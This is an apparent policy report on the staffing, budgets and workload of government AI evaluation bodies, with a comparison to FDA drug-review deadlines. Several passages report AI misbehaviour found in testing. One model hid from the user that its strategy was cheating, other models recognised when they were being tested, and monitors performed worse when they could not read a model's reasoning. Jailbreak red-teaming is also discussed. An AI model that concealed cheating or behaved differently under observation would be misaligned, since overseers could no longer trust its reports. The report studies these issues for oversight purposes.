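Retesting a fix means repeating the attack and trying variations of it. The fix can be quick: in 2025, OpenAI took one business day to repair flaws behind an attack that had worked about half the time. OpenAI also worked to block the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that UK AISI reported before the launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Testers may never reach a round in which they find nothing, so an agency needs a rule for when to stop.

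The company can also review the report before it is published. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A licensing agency would presumably not give applicants a veto, but it would still have to keep their confidential information out of anything it published.

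| Stage | Scarce people | Work for computers | Reusable for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Subject experts, test engineers | Trial runs | Yes, until models solve nearly everything |
| Access and secure computing | Security engineers | Hosting, monitoring | Mostly |
| Drawing out ability | Experienced evaluators | Nearly all the runs | Scaffolds, with adjustments |
| Reading transcripts | Evaluators who know the tasks | First search for suspicious runs | Search tools, but not conclusions |
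| Checking safeguards | Skilled attackers | Automated attacks | Known attacks and techniques |
| Writing up | Evaluators, lawyers | Charts, drafts | Format and methods |
| Retesting after fixes | Skilled attackers | Repeats of old attacks | Library of past attacks |

### An estimate in evaluator-weeks

An evaluator-week is 40 hours of one evaluator's work. The estimate below covers a small test and a large one. The small test examines a new version of a familiar model in two risk areas. The large test examines a company's new leading model in four risk areas (hacking, biology, autonomous work and deception) and includes several rounds of attacks on its safeguards.

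| Stage | Small test | Large test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing and adapting tests | 1 | 12 | Half a week or 3 weeks per area |
| Access and secure computing | 1 | 4 | Half a week or 1 week per area |
| Drawing out ability | 2 | 24 | 1 person for 1 week, or 2 people for 3 weeks, per area |
| Reading transcripts | 2 | 19 | 385 runs per area at half an hour each; people read a fifth of them or all |
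| Checking safeguards | 2 | 20 | 2 people for 1 week, or 4 people for 5 weeks |
| Writing up | 1 | 8 | Half a week or 2 weeks per area |
| Retesting after fixes | 1 | 10 | Half the effort of the safeguard check |
| **Total** | **10** | **97** | |

Only two of these inputs come from tests: the 385 runs that METR's monitor searched and the roughly five weeks that the red teams had GPT-5.6. The numbers of people, the half hour per transcript and the other durations are inferences, so the result is a rough estimate of between 10 and 100 evaluator-weeks per model.

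IFP's budget provides a rough check. Its $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring would pay for 39 people at IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical post. That is about 1,700 evaluator-weeks a year. UK AISI tested about 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If CAISI tested as many and spent half of its 1,700 evaluator-weeks on them, each model would get about 57. This falls within the range, but IFP's budget is a proposal, and IFP compared it with the staffing of UK AISI and similar bodies.

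Neither total includes building new tests. If an agency spent IFP's full $24.6 million on building them every year, that would add about 200 evaluator-weeks for each of 15 models, twice the work of running the large test. The true figure would be lower because IFP's sum also covers standards. An agency's workload may therefore depend more on how long its tests stay useful than on anything it does during a review.

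### Comparison with the 30-day window

Two or three evaluators could complete the small test within the 30 days that the June 2026 executive order allows. The large test would need about 23 people working at once.

The order mainly concerns hacking, however. In the large case, testing a model's abilities in one area would take about 17 evaluator-weeks, or about 30 days for four people. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would also have fit within 30 days, and UK AISI and Apollo had far less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thirty days looks adequate for a capability test in a single area if the agency has its tests and secure computers ready on the first day.

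Repeated attacks on the safeguards are harder to fit into the 30 days. The private red teams worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and UK AISI began testing the safeguards for GPT-5 about three months before release. Hiring more attackers would help find weaknesses sooner, but they would still have to wait for the company to fix each one. If the company agreed, evaluators could continue after the 30 days, while only trusted partners had the model. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for an additional outside assessor would add a step to the same 30 days unless the government extended the period.

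Sometimes the company itself needs longer. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Evaluators who start while the company is still changing the safeguards may have to repeat much of their work.

### Why the work is growing

As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks to find their limits. METR pays people to complete most of its tasks to measure how long they take humans. Timing three people takes six hours of work for a two-hour task and 120 hours, or three weeks of skilled work, for a 40-hour task. The model's runs get longer too. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for software vulnerabilities over several days while the testers supervised and redirected the work.

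Evaluators also have to consider whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. UK AISI found signs of this in 3.2% of its ordinary sabotage tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 9% of those where the sabotage had already begun. Apollo saw the model mention that it was being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean that the model noticed tests less often or that it mentioned them less often. Evaluators need more realistic tests and more time with the transcripts to tell which.

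METR doubts that tests before release can settle whether a model poses a risk of loss of control. If future models misbehave less, evaluators will want to know whether training made them safer or only better at avoiding detection, and METR thinks finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a company's internal incidents, its controls on its own AI agents and the effect of AI on its research. METR's two broader risk assessments in 2026 ran from February to March and from August to October, so such an investigation may take two or three months.

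More frequent releases add to the testing workload. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 between November 2025 and July 2026. In August, it published an update on GPT-5.6 with new sections on biology, hacking, self-improvement and safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. METR published six model evaluations with companies in 2025, but only two in the first nine months of 2026. Its broader assessments probably explain some of the drop.

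### How much automation and shared tests can save

OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 A100 chips for 29 days, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best attack succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. UK AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round, so the automated searches did not replace skilled attackers.

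Reading transcripts is a better candidate for automation. If an AI monitor could reliably pick out the 20% of runs that people need to read, the large test would take about 82 evaluator-weeks instead of 97. UK AISI has released two tools for this kind of work, Inspect Scout and Transect. A third tool, optstop, ends a series of runs once the result is precise enough, which mainly saves computing power.

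UK AISI found that automated monitors were much less reliable when they saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions than when they could also read its reasoning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described a strategy as cheating, then left this out of its message to the user. If a company withholds the reasoning, the agency's staff have to do more of the checking themselves.

Agencies can also share the work of building tests. UK AISI publishes its testing software for others to use, and in July 2026 it worked with CAISI to test Kimi K3's hacking abilities. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help CAISI build tests for weapons risks. But a widely used test is more likely to end up in a model's training data, so agencies have to either keep it secret from the start or replace it once that happens.

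Testers who return for each new model also save time. OpenAI says its regular red teams already know its rules and systems, so they don't start from scratch. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks against new safeguards, which takes little labour once someone has collected the jailbreaks.

### When a new version needs a new test

An agency could save the most labour by giving the large test only to versions that need it. If it received 15 versions a year, giving all of them the large test would take 1,455 evaluator-weeks. If only five needed the large test and the other ten needed the small one, the total would be 585 evaluator-weeks, or 60% less.

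Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers more access to a model the more it has changed. For a minor update, testers might only query the model. A significant jump in ability would call for some access to its internal workings and much more information about it. For a still larger jump, testers might get full access, including the ability to retrain the model. A licensing agency could similarly run longer tests for larger changes.

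OpenAI already uses a rule of this kind within a model family. After concluding that GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't reached the company's highest level of hacking risk, it applied that conclusion to the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they had scored lower than Sol on simpler tests.

METR has also extended an assessment to future models. It treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small improvement on GPT-5 and estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance in the next six months. It expected a time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026, and judged the risks it was studying to be low even at 20 hours. This conclusion depended partly on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified and assumed no sudden break in the trend. By June, METR could no longer say whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was nearer 11 hours or 270. An agency that cleared future versions in this way would need to set an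 expiry date for the clearance.

The agency would also need to test for changes that the company doesn't consider a new model. After its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. This checkpoint completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks, which no model had done before. If an exemption had covered everything called Mythos Preview, the agency would have missed this improvement. A short automated test of every checkpoint, with a full test whenever scores rose sharply, would be more likely to catch it.

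## The budgets, staff and pay of government AI evaluators

CAISI, the US government's main AI testing office, has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. If 25 people did nothing but test models, they could finish about eleven a year of the larger tests described in the last section. But CAISI's staff also write standards, study Chinese models and answer a growing number of requests from other agencies.

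Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. It also lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has closer ties to the rest of its government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it does not license models, so a staff shortage at the office would not delay releases.

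| Body | Budget | Staff, all roles | Legal powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million appropriated for 2026, about $15 million with a loan | 20–30 full-time, mostly technical (2026) | None; it tests by agreement |
| UK AISI | About $80–90 million a year (2026, inferred from press comparisons) | More than three times CAISI's (July 2026), so more than 60–90 | No direct regulatory powers; it tests by agreement |
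| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125, including lawyers and economists (2025) | Can evaluate, restrict and fine, but does not license (since August 2026) |

### Why the published budgets disagree

Congress gave CAISI its $10 million in the spending law for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, the instructions that came with the law set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

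CAISI also had a $10 million loan for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The $15 million figure that IFP and Transformer use is the appropriation plus half of this loan.

Estimates of how much more Britain spends differ mainly over whether to count the American loan. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which would be just under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain.

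Some sources give larger ratios because they compare different things. The America First Policy Institute says UK AISI has had over ten times as much money as CAISI, but it counts all the funding committed since each body began, more than $330 million in Britain and $30 million in the United States. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of UK AISI's, probably by comparing CAISI's $10 million a year with the British institute's initial £100 million.

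The loan period ended on 30 September 2026. Unless the Commerce Department has found money elsewhere, CAISI has had about a third less to spend since then, just as the government has begun to rely on it more.

### What a larger centre would cost

IFP's estimate starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a figure based on NIST's ratio of operating costs to salaries, to cover benefits, offices and other running costs. The result is $351,360 per employee, or about $350,000. IFP uses the same figure for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

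IFP then estimated how many people each of CAISI's tasks would need, partly by talking to evaluation organisations. Dividing IFP's published cost for a task by $351,360 gives the estimated headcount for that task.

| Work of a fully equipped CAISI | Cost a year | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Building tests and writing standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
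| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contractors and computing | Up to $32 million | About 36 |
| **Total** | **Up to $84 million** | **About 184** |

IFP adds 10% to the cost of staff for other overhead, then adds 10% of the new sum for contractors and 8% for computing. Working backwards from IFP's totals gives about 184 people for the $84 million centre and about 57 for a "limited" centre costing $26 million. The same arithmetic gives 22 people for a budget of $10 million and 33 for $15 million. CAISI's actual staff of 20 to 30 is close to that, so IFP's cost per person looks about right.

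The limited centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, covering risks such as weapons, hacking and hidden backdoors, but it would have to leave out many secondary tasks. The equipped centre could test more widely and more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies and help run a network through which banks, utilities and others would report AI-enabled attacks.

IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that the Trump administration had already given CAISI in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Those tasks did not include licensing. A licensing agency would need more lawyers and decision-makers, but perhaps fewer people for work such as promoting American standards abroad.

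The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a larger CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The annual cost works out to about $840,000 to $1 million for each technical employee. IFP's equipped centre would cost about $570,000 for each of the 148 people in its four main lines of work.

Much of the difference probably comes from secure computing. IFP's 8% amounts to less than $6 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists wants the centre to have its own computers, cut off from outside networks and protected against attack by foreign governments, so that evaluators could hold a copy of a model's weights. They would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one 2024 model. But the computers would be hard to secure. The memo cites researchers who think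 no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough, so the government would have to pay for new security research as well as a building. The centre would also give the president emergency assessments of AI threats.

An agency that tested models on the companies' servers, as METR did with GPT-5.6, might manage with a computing budget close to IFP's. It would need the more expensive facility if the law required it to examine the weights independently, or if its tests used secret data about nuclear weapons.

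According to the memo, construction of the secure facility would begin 12 to 18 months after the project starts. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay might therefore end before a new regulator had anywhere secure to store a model. The Federation of American Scientists suggests borrowing classified computers from the Department of Energy's laboratories in the meantime.

### The fight over the 2027 budget

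President Trump signed the 2026 spending law in January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). At the time, few people in Congress were talking about making CAISI several times larger. By April the White House had requested $27 million for 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, says the increase would pay for 34 new AI positions. That would bring the staff to 54 to 64 people, about the size of IFP's limited centre. IFP notes that the White House prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how good AI had become at hacking.

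*NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the request as $28 million. This seems to include a further $0.9 million that the House committee's briefing lists as an adjustment to existing AI spending.

The same request would cut the rest of NIST sharply. Excluding one-off projects that members of Congress had added, NIST's budget would fall from $1,184 million to $854 million. The House version gave NIST more overall than the request did, but it still cut funding for the laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, by 14%. IFP suggests that NIST's leaders could enlarge CAISI without Congress by moving money from other laboratory work. They have considerable freedom to do so, but the money would come from laboratories already facing cuts.

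In an April letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House urged the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to fully fund NIST's AI work. The committee approved its spending bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28.

A separate dispute was over how much spending Congress would authorise, rather than appropriate. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, $7 million a year less than the White House had requested.

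The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in his draft Great American AI Act. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for this bill. Obernolte said nobody could yet know how much money CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, so the committee's bill could still limit hiring even if CAISI had a larger budget.

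None of these proposals had produced new money by early December. The Great American AI Act was still a draft in July, when Transformer judged that it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because of a provision overriding state AI laws. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 spending bills on 12 November. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and Congress had not settled the 2027 funding levels.

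A stopgap law normally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate of spending and stops them from starting anything new. CAISI therefore entered December with about $10 million a year and no firm basis for hiring the 34 people. Even if Congress approved the full request that month, more than two months of the fiscal year would already have passed.

### Pay, hiring rules and security checks

Federal law limits what CAISI can pay, however large its budget. The top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. Agencies can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the Office of Personnel Management, but salary and bonuses together normally cannot exceed $250,600. The America First Policy Institute compares this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The best-paid researchers earn far more, and Meta reportedly offered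 one a package worth as much as $1.5 billion.

Matching a $500,000 salary for the 148 people in IFP's four main lines of work would cost CAISI another $45 million a year. This is a small sum for the federal government, but to spend it on salaries CAISI would need an exemption from the pay rules as well as an appropriation. The Office of Personnel Management can already allow "critical position pay" above the usual maximum, and NIST can put senior scientists on a higher scale.

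CAISI has recruited some very good people despite low pay. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety, and Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Many AI researchers choose an employer partly for its mission, so a small office can fill its posts with people willing to take a large pay cut, but an agency trying to hire 150 might not find enough of them.

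Hiring is also slow. For most federal jobs, managers must follow set procedures for ranking applicants and choosing whom to interview. The Office of Personnel Management lets agencies skip most of these steps for technical AI posts through 2028, and agencies often use this "direct-hire authority". The America First Policy Institute says that finding suitable candidates is now harder than getting them through the process, so another exemption would probably help less than higher pay.

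Classified work further shrinks the pool of candidates. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run the June executive order's classified benchmarks. They need some of the same specialists as CAISI, but with security clearances, which normally go only to US citizens. The America First Policy Institute says that most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals. If so, the government normally could not clear most of the people who know the models best, whatever salary it offered.

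Those who do qualify may have to sell their shares. Conflict-of-interest rules stop federal employees from working on decisions that would affect their own investments, and AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Someone who owned Anthropic stock would have a financial interest in decisions about Anthropic's models and in decisions that delayed a rival. A recruit might therefore give up a stake in a fast-growing company as well as more than half of their salary. Relaxing the rules would help recruitment, but a company that was refused a licence could then argue in court that the evaluator stood to gain from the refusal.

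### Leadership and publication

CAISI had trouble keeping a director throughout 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A licensing agency would presumably recruit many of its evaluators from the companies it regulated, and potential recruits could see from Burns's case that they might lose the job because of where they used to work.

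His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported his resignation in July. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was doing the job in addition to his own. Raman is a mechanical engineer who had joined NIST only that spring.

In October a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the official said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Three people would be at least a tenth of CAISI's staff. By November, according to the Associated Press, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally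 to a White House office, and the centre had lost other staff.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, in which case a company waiting for a licence might get a quicker decision but have less reason to expect the same treatment as its rivals.

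In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two months earlier, the White House had asked Congress for $5 million for CAISI to research and publish such assessments.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again. He argued in his letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), that outside researchers and companies benefit from the findings, citing CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Members of Congress asked more questions in August, but CAISI had not resumed publishing by early November.

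The halt makes CAISI's capacity harder to judge. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI's smaller staff may have found less, or the companies may not have been free to describe what it found. The halt may also hurt recruitment, because researchers who work in secret cannot show their results to future employers.

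### Attempts to recruit more evaluators

The largest recruitment effort so far is the U.S. Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025. It offers one- or two-year jobs at federal agencies to groups of 1,000 technical workers, under managers from private companies. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, which suggests that many technical workers would consider government service despite the pay. Far fewer are likely to be hired, however, and few are likely to have tested frontier models.

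Agencies have to pay Tech Force members from their own budgets, so CAISI, with $10 million a year, could not take many of them. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to spend $50 million to cover a third of the salaries and to give CAISI preferential access to the recruits. Short terms are also a problem for a regulator, because reviews in Carpenter's model go faster when staff know the individual companies, and recruits would soon leave with that knowledge.

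The institute also proposes a part-time reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. The reserve would be better suited to building tests than to licensing. A reservist employed by OpenAI could write a hard biology test, but would have a conflict of interest in judging a model from OpenAI or one of its competitors.

Another of its proposals would let an agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules, as the Pentagon already can. Twenty hires would nearly double CAISI's staff. This proposal deals with the pay cap more directly than the others for quick recruitment.

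Agencies can already borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres, and the lending organisation can share the cost. The Pentagon has a similar exchange with private companies, which the America First Policy Institute would extend to AI posts across the government. IFP considers borrowed staff a stopgap that would not be enough even for the limited $26 million centre. It favours a NIST foundation, which could use money from companies and philanthropists to pay for fellowships. Two successive Congresses have considered a bill to create one, but neither passed it. If CAISI became a licensing agency, Congress would also have to decide whether companies waiting for licences could donate to the foundation.

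## Do overloaded reviewers delay approvals or lower their standards?

CAISI and UK AISI have tested too few models for anyone to measure how staff numbers affect their work, and neither can refuse a release. The US drug regulator, the FDA, and the US Patent and Trademark Office have handled far more cases, and researchers have used their records to study what reviewers do when time is short. The FDA approved drugs faster when it had more staff. Patent examiners who had less time for each application granted more patents. Whether deadlines have let more unsafe drugs onto the market is still disputed.

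### The 1992 drug law

A slow FDA review keeps a new drug off the market, whereas human trials can start 30 days after the company files its plans unless the FDA objects. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the agency's critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected.

Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay user fees, which are charges on applicants that fund the agency reviewing them. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and in return accepted deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and $573,500 by 2004, and companies also paid annual charges on their factories and products. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,408 staff in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000, according to Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*

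The FDA had to review 90% of priority drugs, those that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, within six months. For standard drugs the limit was 12 months, which Congress reduced to 10 when it renewed the programme in 1997. The agency can meet a deadline without approving the drug, because it only has to send the company a decision. If it doesn't approve the drug, its letter must set out the specific deficiencies.

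If the FDA misses a deadline, the company keeps waiting. No law requires the agency to be on time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but Congress must periodically renew the fees that companies pay, and it considers the agency's punctuality when it does. By 2008 these fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, so many reviewers could have lost their jobs if the agency had been persistently late.

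Approval times fell a great deal after 1992, but they had been falling before. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, give these figures for the time from application to approval:

| Period | Mean, months | Median, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First user fee act, from 1992 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Second user fee act, from 1997 | 16.1 | 12.3 |

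These times are longer than the deadlines because many drugs go through more than one round of review. The Act introduced new funding and new deadlines at the same time, so comparing the years before and after it can't separate their effects.

### How much faster more staff made reviews

Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times For New Drugs*, tried to separate the effect of staff numbers from the effect of user fees. They studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, a period in which the drug centre's staff grew both before and after the Act. Review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of staff funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies.

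The timing of the hiring supports this. Staff numbers began rising about five years before the Act, and approval times also began falling before it. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), Carpenter called attempts to find any effect of the Act beyond the extra staff "unrevealing".

The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. *Commands and Estimates*, Carpenter's technical notes for the study, reports results under several assumptions about how approval times vary. In the models that controlled for both company and disease, approval times fell by 2.4 to 6.0 months per 100 additional staff. A 1% increase in staff was associated with a 1.4% to 3.1% shorter median approval time. If reviewers were just dividing up a fixed amount of work, 1% more staff would save only about 1% of the time. Queueing theory predicts a larger saving for an agency working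 close to its capacity.

A rough check suggests that 3.3 months may be too high. At that rate, the 372 people the drug centre added between 1992 and 2000 would have cut approval times by about 12 months, and the mean did fall by about 12 months between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. But staffing would then explain the whole fall, leaving no effect from better computers, clearer guidance to companies, pressure from AIDS patients or other changes. Carpenter's models allow for a steady trend over time, but he acknowledges that an observational study cannot separate the effect of staffing from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Staffing also varied less across the study's 843 applications than that number suggests, because every drug filed in a given year faced roughly the same number of reviewers.

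Philipson and colleagues found that the Act sped up approvals. Among the 662 new drugs they studied, approval times fell by about 1.7% a year before the Act, by 9% to 10% a year during its first five years, and by about 5% a year in the next five. This does not contradict the 2003 study, because Philipson and colleagues did not control for staff numbers, so their estimate includes the effect of the staff the fees paid for.

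### The FDA's staff cuts in 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 full-time staff from the FDA, nearly a fifth of the agency's workforce. The department said it would spare drug reviewers and factory inspectors. But reviewers depend on project managers, lawyers and computer specialists, so cutting those jobs can reduce an agency's reviewing capacity even if all the reviewers stay.

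The clearest sign of delay came in June, when KalVista announced that the FDA would miss its 17 June deadline for a decision on the company's new pill for a rare swelling disorder. The announcement cited the agency's heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA had not asked for more data, and it approved the drug in early July, less than three weeks late. A staff shortage seems to have caused a short delay, with no sign that the agency skipped part of the review.

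Other missed deadlines are harder to attribute to the cuts. The FDA missed its 1 April deadline for Novavax's Covid vaccine, but the layoffs only began that day. A standard review takes ten months, so reviewers had done most of the work on a drug due in spring 2025 by the end of 2024. Counting missed deadlines in the first few months would therefore understate the effect of losing staff.

The 2025 cuts also show why the figure of 3.3 months per 100 staff shouldn't be applied mechanically. For the 3,500 people cut, it would predict a delay of nearly ten years. But the estimate describes a drug centre of well under 2,000 people that grew gradually, while the cuts were sudden, covered the whole agency and officially left the reviewers in place.

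### Drugs approved just before a deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Carpenter and two medical researchers, Zucker and Avorn, started a long argument. It compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. In the original version, 14% of the drugs approved close to a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

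FDA officials found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's list had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported corrected rates of 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others. After the correction, the first rate was three times the second instead of nearly five times, but the gap in percentage points was about the same. The result rests on few cases, about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

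A longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. It estimated how likely the agency was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug it had not yet approved. After the six-month deadline took effect, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. By month eight the chance had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the Act.

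The results for standard drugs are stronger evidence that the deadline itself was responsible. When Congress moved the limit from 12 months to 10, approvals in month ten became much more common. A gradual change, such as better computers, would not have moved approvals to a particular month.

Carpenter and colleagues then compared what happened after approval to drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline and to the rest of a set of 337, allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These estimates are very uncertain. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

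The most plausible explanation is that deadlines rush the last weeks of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, some FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time for both. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. A hurried reviewer might therefore correctly approve a drug but give it an inadequate warning.

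The safety result faces serious objections. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, reanalysed it with corrected data and additional controls, and found that the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. A later paper by Schick, Miller and colleagues, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), found that little of the easily measured information in a drug review predicts serious problems after approval. If reviewers could not have foreseen the problems, more review time would not have prevented them.

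The overall rate of safety problems did not clearly rise after 1992 either. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the Act. Philipson and colleagues found that companies or regulators withdrew 2% to 3% of drugs in both periods. Nardinelli co-wrote the Begosh paper and both papers led by Schick, so those three are not independent checks on one another.

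Both sides could be partly right. The Act paid for more reviewers as well as setting deadlines, and the extra reviewers may have improved most decisions while the deadlines made some worse. Selection might also make drugs approved later safer than those approved shortly before their first deadline, even if nobody rushed. The earlier drugs passed on the first attempt, while many of the later ones were sent back and returned with more evidence. The 2012 study also includes only approved drugs, so it cannot show whether deadlines led to more hasty refusals.

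### Surges at the end of the month and year

Reviewers also seem to hurry when no official deadline is near. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers more than 8,000 drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, most of them since 1980. Almost 19% came in December, more than twice the average for the other months. In the United States, approvals were about 45% more common in the last ten days of a month than earlier in the month.

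In the week before Thanksgiving, approvals rose only in America. Before Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in America or Europe. Official targets don't explain the December peak, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. Nor does the FDA's financial year, which ends in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

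Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The American and European estimates were similar, although the American one was only weakly significant. Drugs approved at the end of a month showed a similar pattern.

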